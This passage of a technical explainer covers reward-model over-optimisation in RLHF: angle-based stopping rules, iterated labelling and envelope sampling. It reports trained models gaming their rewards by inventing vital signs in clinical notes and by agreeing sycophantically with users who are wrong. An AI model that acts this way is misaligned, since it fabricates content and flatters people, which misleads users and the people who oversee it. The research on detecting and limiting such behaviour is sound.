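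In the example, the first part of the path runs parallel to the proxy, so cos φ is 1. Along the edge, cos φ is 0.32. With θ at 36.9 degrees the threshold is 0.6, so the agent should stop when it reaches the edge, where the true return is highest. If the designer knew that the proxy was accurate to within 18 degrees, the threshold would be below 0.32 and the agent could safely continue to the corner.

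A limit on distance alone cannot identify this point. With steps of length 0.01 in the square, the agent takes about 53 steps to reach the edge and 33 along it. Every step satisfies the limit, but the proxy gain per step falls by two thirds at the turn. The limit also rules out a single jump from the start to the edge, which is 53 times longer than allowed but safe for every reward within θ. A trust region fixes its radius in advance, whereas this test allows a distance proportional to the step's proxy gain.

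The gain per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope is convex, so it contains this line, and the agent would have taken it instead. Therefore, once a step fails the test, all later steps fail too.

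The corollary to the theorem turns this into a rule to stop before the first step whose gain per distance is below sin θ · ‖r̄‖. Karwowski and colleagues also claim that the resulting policy has the best worst-case true return on the path. This may not hold when the path turns several times, because the reward that would lose from the next step may have gained a lot earlier, while the reward that has gained least so far would still improve. However, no reward within θ loses anything up to the stopping point, which is enough for safety.

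The inequality in the paper's pseudocode is reversed. An agent that followed it would stop before taking its first step, which is the safest step on the path, so an implementation should follow the corollary instead.

### What the stopping rule costs

To find out how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true return, Karwowski and colleagues generated gridworlds, cliff-walking problems, trees and random decision processes with up to 512 states. For each, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward and used ten blends of the two as proxies. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true return dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 resulting data points. Drops were larger when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was larger, but the number of states made no significant difference. Randomly drawn rewards are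 not much like rewards that people design, so the 19.3 per cent does not estimate how often the problem arises in practice.

With the stopping rule there were no drops at all, but the rule gave up a lot of true reward.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random decision processes | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Gridworlds | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Gridworlds with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
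| Cliff walking | 44% | 42–44% |

The square shows where these losses come from. The rewards within 36.9 degrees of the proxy span 74 degrees, and only a quarter of that range gives a negative value in the second state. The rule stops because of this quarter, although continuing would do better under every other reward in the range. In the experiments, four runs in five had no drop to prevent. The loss was small when θ was small, so the rule is most useful for proxies that are already good.

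These experiments also gave the rule the correct angle, which a designer would have to estimate. If the true angle is larger than θ, the policy can in the worst case do as badly as one trained without the rule. An overestimate only makes the agent stop too early. If the angle exceeds 90 degrees, no step is safe for every candidate reward. The angle in the three-action example is 145 degrees, so the rule would forbid even the first step if given the correct θ, although the true return at first doubles. Euclidean distance doesn't account for how rarely the starting policy takes the overrated action.

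The test also needs occupancy measures. In large problems, an agent can only estimate these from sampled runs, which takes time and adds noise. For a language model, the occupancy vector would have an entry for every possible text.

The stopping point can also be used to decide when to gather more information. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that follows the proxy until the test fails, then consults an oracle that returns a better proxy and a smaller θ, and continues. If the oracle's angles shrink to zero, the algorithm reaches the optimal policy for the true reward after a finite number of consultations. In practice, the oracle would be people who judge the policy's behaviour, and their judgements would take most of the effort.

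### Labels that follow the policy

TRPO re-estimates its advantages after every update, so an error in them affects only one step. In the simplest form of RLHF, designers fit the reward model once, to human labels of the starting model's outputs, and do not check it against new labels as the policy moves away from those outputs.

The missing counterpart is to keep collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. The earlier bound on reward error under the next policy shows how often this is needed. Suppose a whole response counts as one action, and the reward model's average error is 0.01 on the newly labelled outputs and at most 1 on any output. If each update moves the policy by a total variation distance of at most 0.01, the average error after ten updates is at most 0.11. After a hundred updates without new labels, the bound is no longer informative.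 If new labels are collected and the model is refitted to the same accuracy every ten updates, the average error stays at or below 0.11 throughout training.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compared its usual method, which gathers human comparisons throughout training, with a version that gathers them only at the beginning. The second version did poorly. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. The early labels captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

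### Evidence from repeated labelling

For language models, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed a similar loop. Its reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few training examples, and a trained policy produces high-scoring responses. So in each round crowdworkers compared responses from the best current policies, and the researchers added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies.

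In a controlled experiment, two policies each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's data compared only responses from the early models, while the second's was an equal mixture of early data, data from best-of-n selection and data from the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Only a third of its data came from the loop, so some of the benefit may come from better responses in general. Crowdworkers' ratings of the models in the loop still did not match the reward models' predictions.

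The practice spread quickly. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers typically repeated the cycle about once a week. The developers of Llama 2, an open language model, kept 1.5 million older comparisons in their data throughout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts all change.

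Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much of the over-optimisation this removes over four rounds, using a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the true score collapsed to negative values once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the supervised starting model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance, and the gap between proxy and true scores had narrowed.

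Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever choices the researchers made. Fitting the reward model to labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels, which suggests that old labels remain useful because they record errors the policy no longer makes.

Each round's starting policy mattered at least as much. Training was most robust when every round restarted from the supervised model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy could not recover from early over-optimisation, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy losing randomness during long training. A policy that writes nearly the same thing every time also gives labellers little to compare. Starting from an average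 of the old and new network weights consistently helped but did not fix the worst runs. Fresh labels therefore worked best when restarts also limited the policy's total distance from the supervised model.

Labelling can also be almost continuous. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons, with a larger reward model simulating the human choices. Their best version sampled sixteen responses to each prompt and requested a comparison of the pair on which 100 variants of the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs. They also projected a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons by extrapolating from fitted curves.

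Fresh labels did not make training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then collapse, even though their labels are never more than a few updates old. Saving an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate avoids the collapse but reduces performance. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive constant to the reward signal for every sampled response. Continuous labelling therefore still needs some control on the updates, of the kind trust-region methods provide.

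The labels also have to come from outside the system. *AERO* (2026) asks an outside judge to label only the pairs on which its reward models disagree, and the reward models label the rest. It trains the policy on both sets of labels but never trains the reward models on their own labels, because that would gradually reinforce their errors.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies repeated labelling to hand-written rewards. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. If the preferences are correct on every pair of runs and a round leaves the optimal policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference under the true reward. This is because the repaired reward agrees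 with all the comparisons between the two policies. If people had preferred the reference, the repaired reward would rank it higher, and the trained policy could not be optimal for that reward.

This guarantee concerns the true objective and puts no limit on the size of a step. It is weak if the reference is poor, but in experiments the method surpassed the reference in all four environments, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations. The method also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a random policy. The preferences were simulated and covered far fewer pairs than the theorem requires. In the glucose task, training on the repaired reward for longer than during the repairs eventually made the policy worse, so the correction was reliable only up to the amount of optimisation after which the preferences had been collected.

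### Errors too rare to sample

A reward model can be accurate on average over the current policy's outputs and still be dangerous to optimise. The earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues has 100 bad outputs with a combined probability of 0.001. The judge's average error is 0.002, yet 71,000 labels on the starting model's outputs were not enough to correct the judge.

Their alternative is to label the outputs that optimisation might make common. Take every reward f within a chosen distance of the judge, and let π_f be the policy that results from optimising the starting model against f. The envelope gives each output the highest probability that any of these policies would give it, and rescales the result to sum to one:

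ρ*(x) = max_f π_f(x) / Z, where Z = Σ_x max_f π_f(x).

After experts label a sample of outputs, the designers correct the judge and optimise against the corrected scores. The shortfall, compared with optimising the true reward, is at most proportional to the variance of the remaining error multiplied by a coverage factor. The variance is taken under the distribution from which the labelled outputs came. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any of the policies π_f and its probability under that distribution.

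The envelope has the smallest possible coverage factor. If a distribution ρ has coverage factor C, then C · ρ(x) is at least max_f π_f(x) for every output x. Summing over all outputs gives C ≥ Z, and the envelope has C = Z.

In the model with 100 bad outputs, every bad output has an envelope probability of at least 1/202 under strong optimisation. The chance of missing a particular one in n draws is then at most e^(−n/202). Summing over all 100 shows that the chance of missing at least one is at most 5 per cent after about 1,540 draws, whereas 71,000 draws were not enough before. No method of choosing outputs could succeed with 71 labels or fewer.

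To sample from the envelope, designers first do a trial run in which they optimise a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge. They then draw outputs from this copy and keep the rarer ones with higher probability. This uses the copy to find exploits before anybody deploys a model trained in this way. The method assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge. As with the angle θ, designers usually cannot verify this.

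In one test, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a second model scored their completeness. The scoring rules rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, so training encouraged the small model to invent them. The researchers used a stronger language model as the reference instead of physicians. It rated eight notes, and another model used these ratings to rewrite the scoring rules. The table shows the result after 128 training updates, averaged over three seeds.

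| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Starting model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models scored higher on completeness than the untrained one, so the proxy alone would not have distinguished them. An earlier version of the experiment, run once with different models, showed the same pattern. The model trained with labels on the starting model's outputs invented vital signs in 17.4 per cent of notes, and the model trained with envelope labels did so in 0.2 per cent.

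The second test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested an incorrect answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. Optimisation against the judge raised the model's rate of wrong answers from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. With 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error after optimisation was still above 33 per cent, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1 per cent. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took more than 14,000 draws from the starting model and 450 from the envelope. The experiment allowed only two answers per question and calculated the effect of optimisation exactly, so it isolates the choice of labels but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

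In iterated RLHF, labels after the first round are collected on a policy that has already trained against the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested one round of this labelling and found it did much better than labels on the starting model. In the sycophancy test, its error was 4.8 per cent after 256 labels. In the clinical test at 64 updates, one round of labelling was about as good as the envelope, with severe fabrication in 1 of 192 notes, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for labels on the starting model.

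It did worse when the judge overrated different outputs by very different amounts. In a simulation with four such bad outputs, the optimised policy concentrated on the most overrated one and rarely produced the other three. The labels therefore corrected one error and left the policy almost as far from optimal as before, whereas 64 envelope labels nearly removed the shortfall. Further rounds could find the remaining errors one at a time, but each would require another training run and another batch of labels, and the policy would meanwhile move to the next error.
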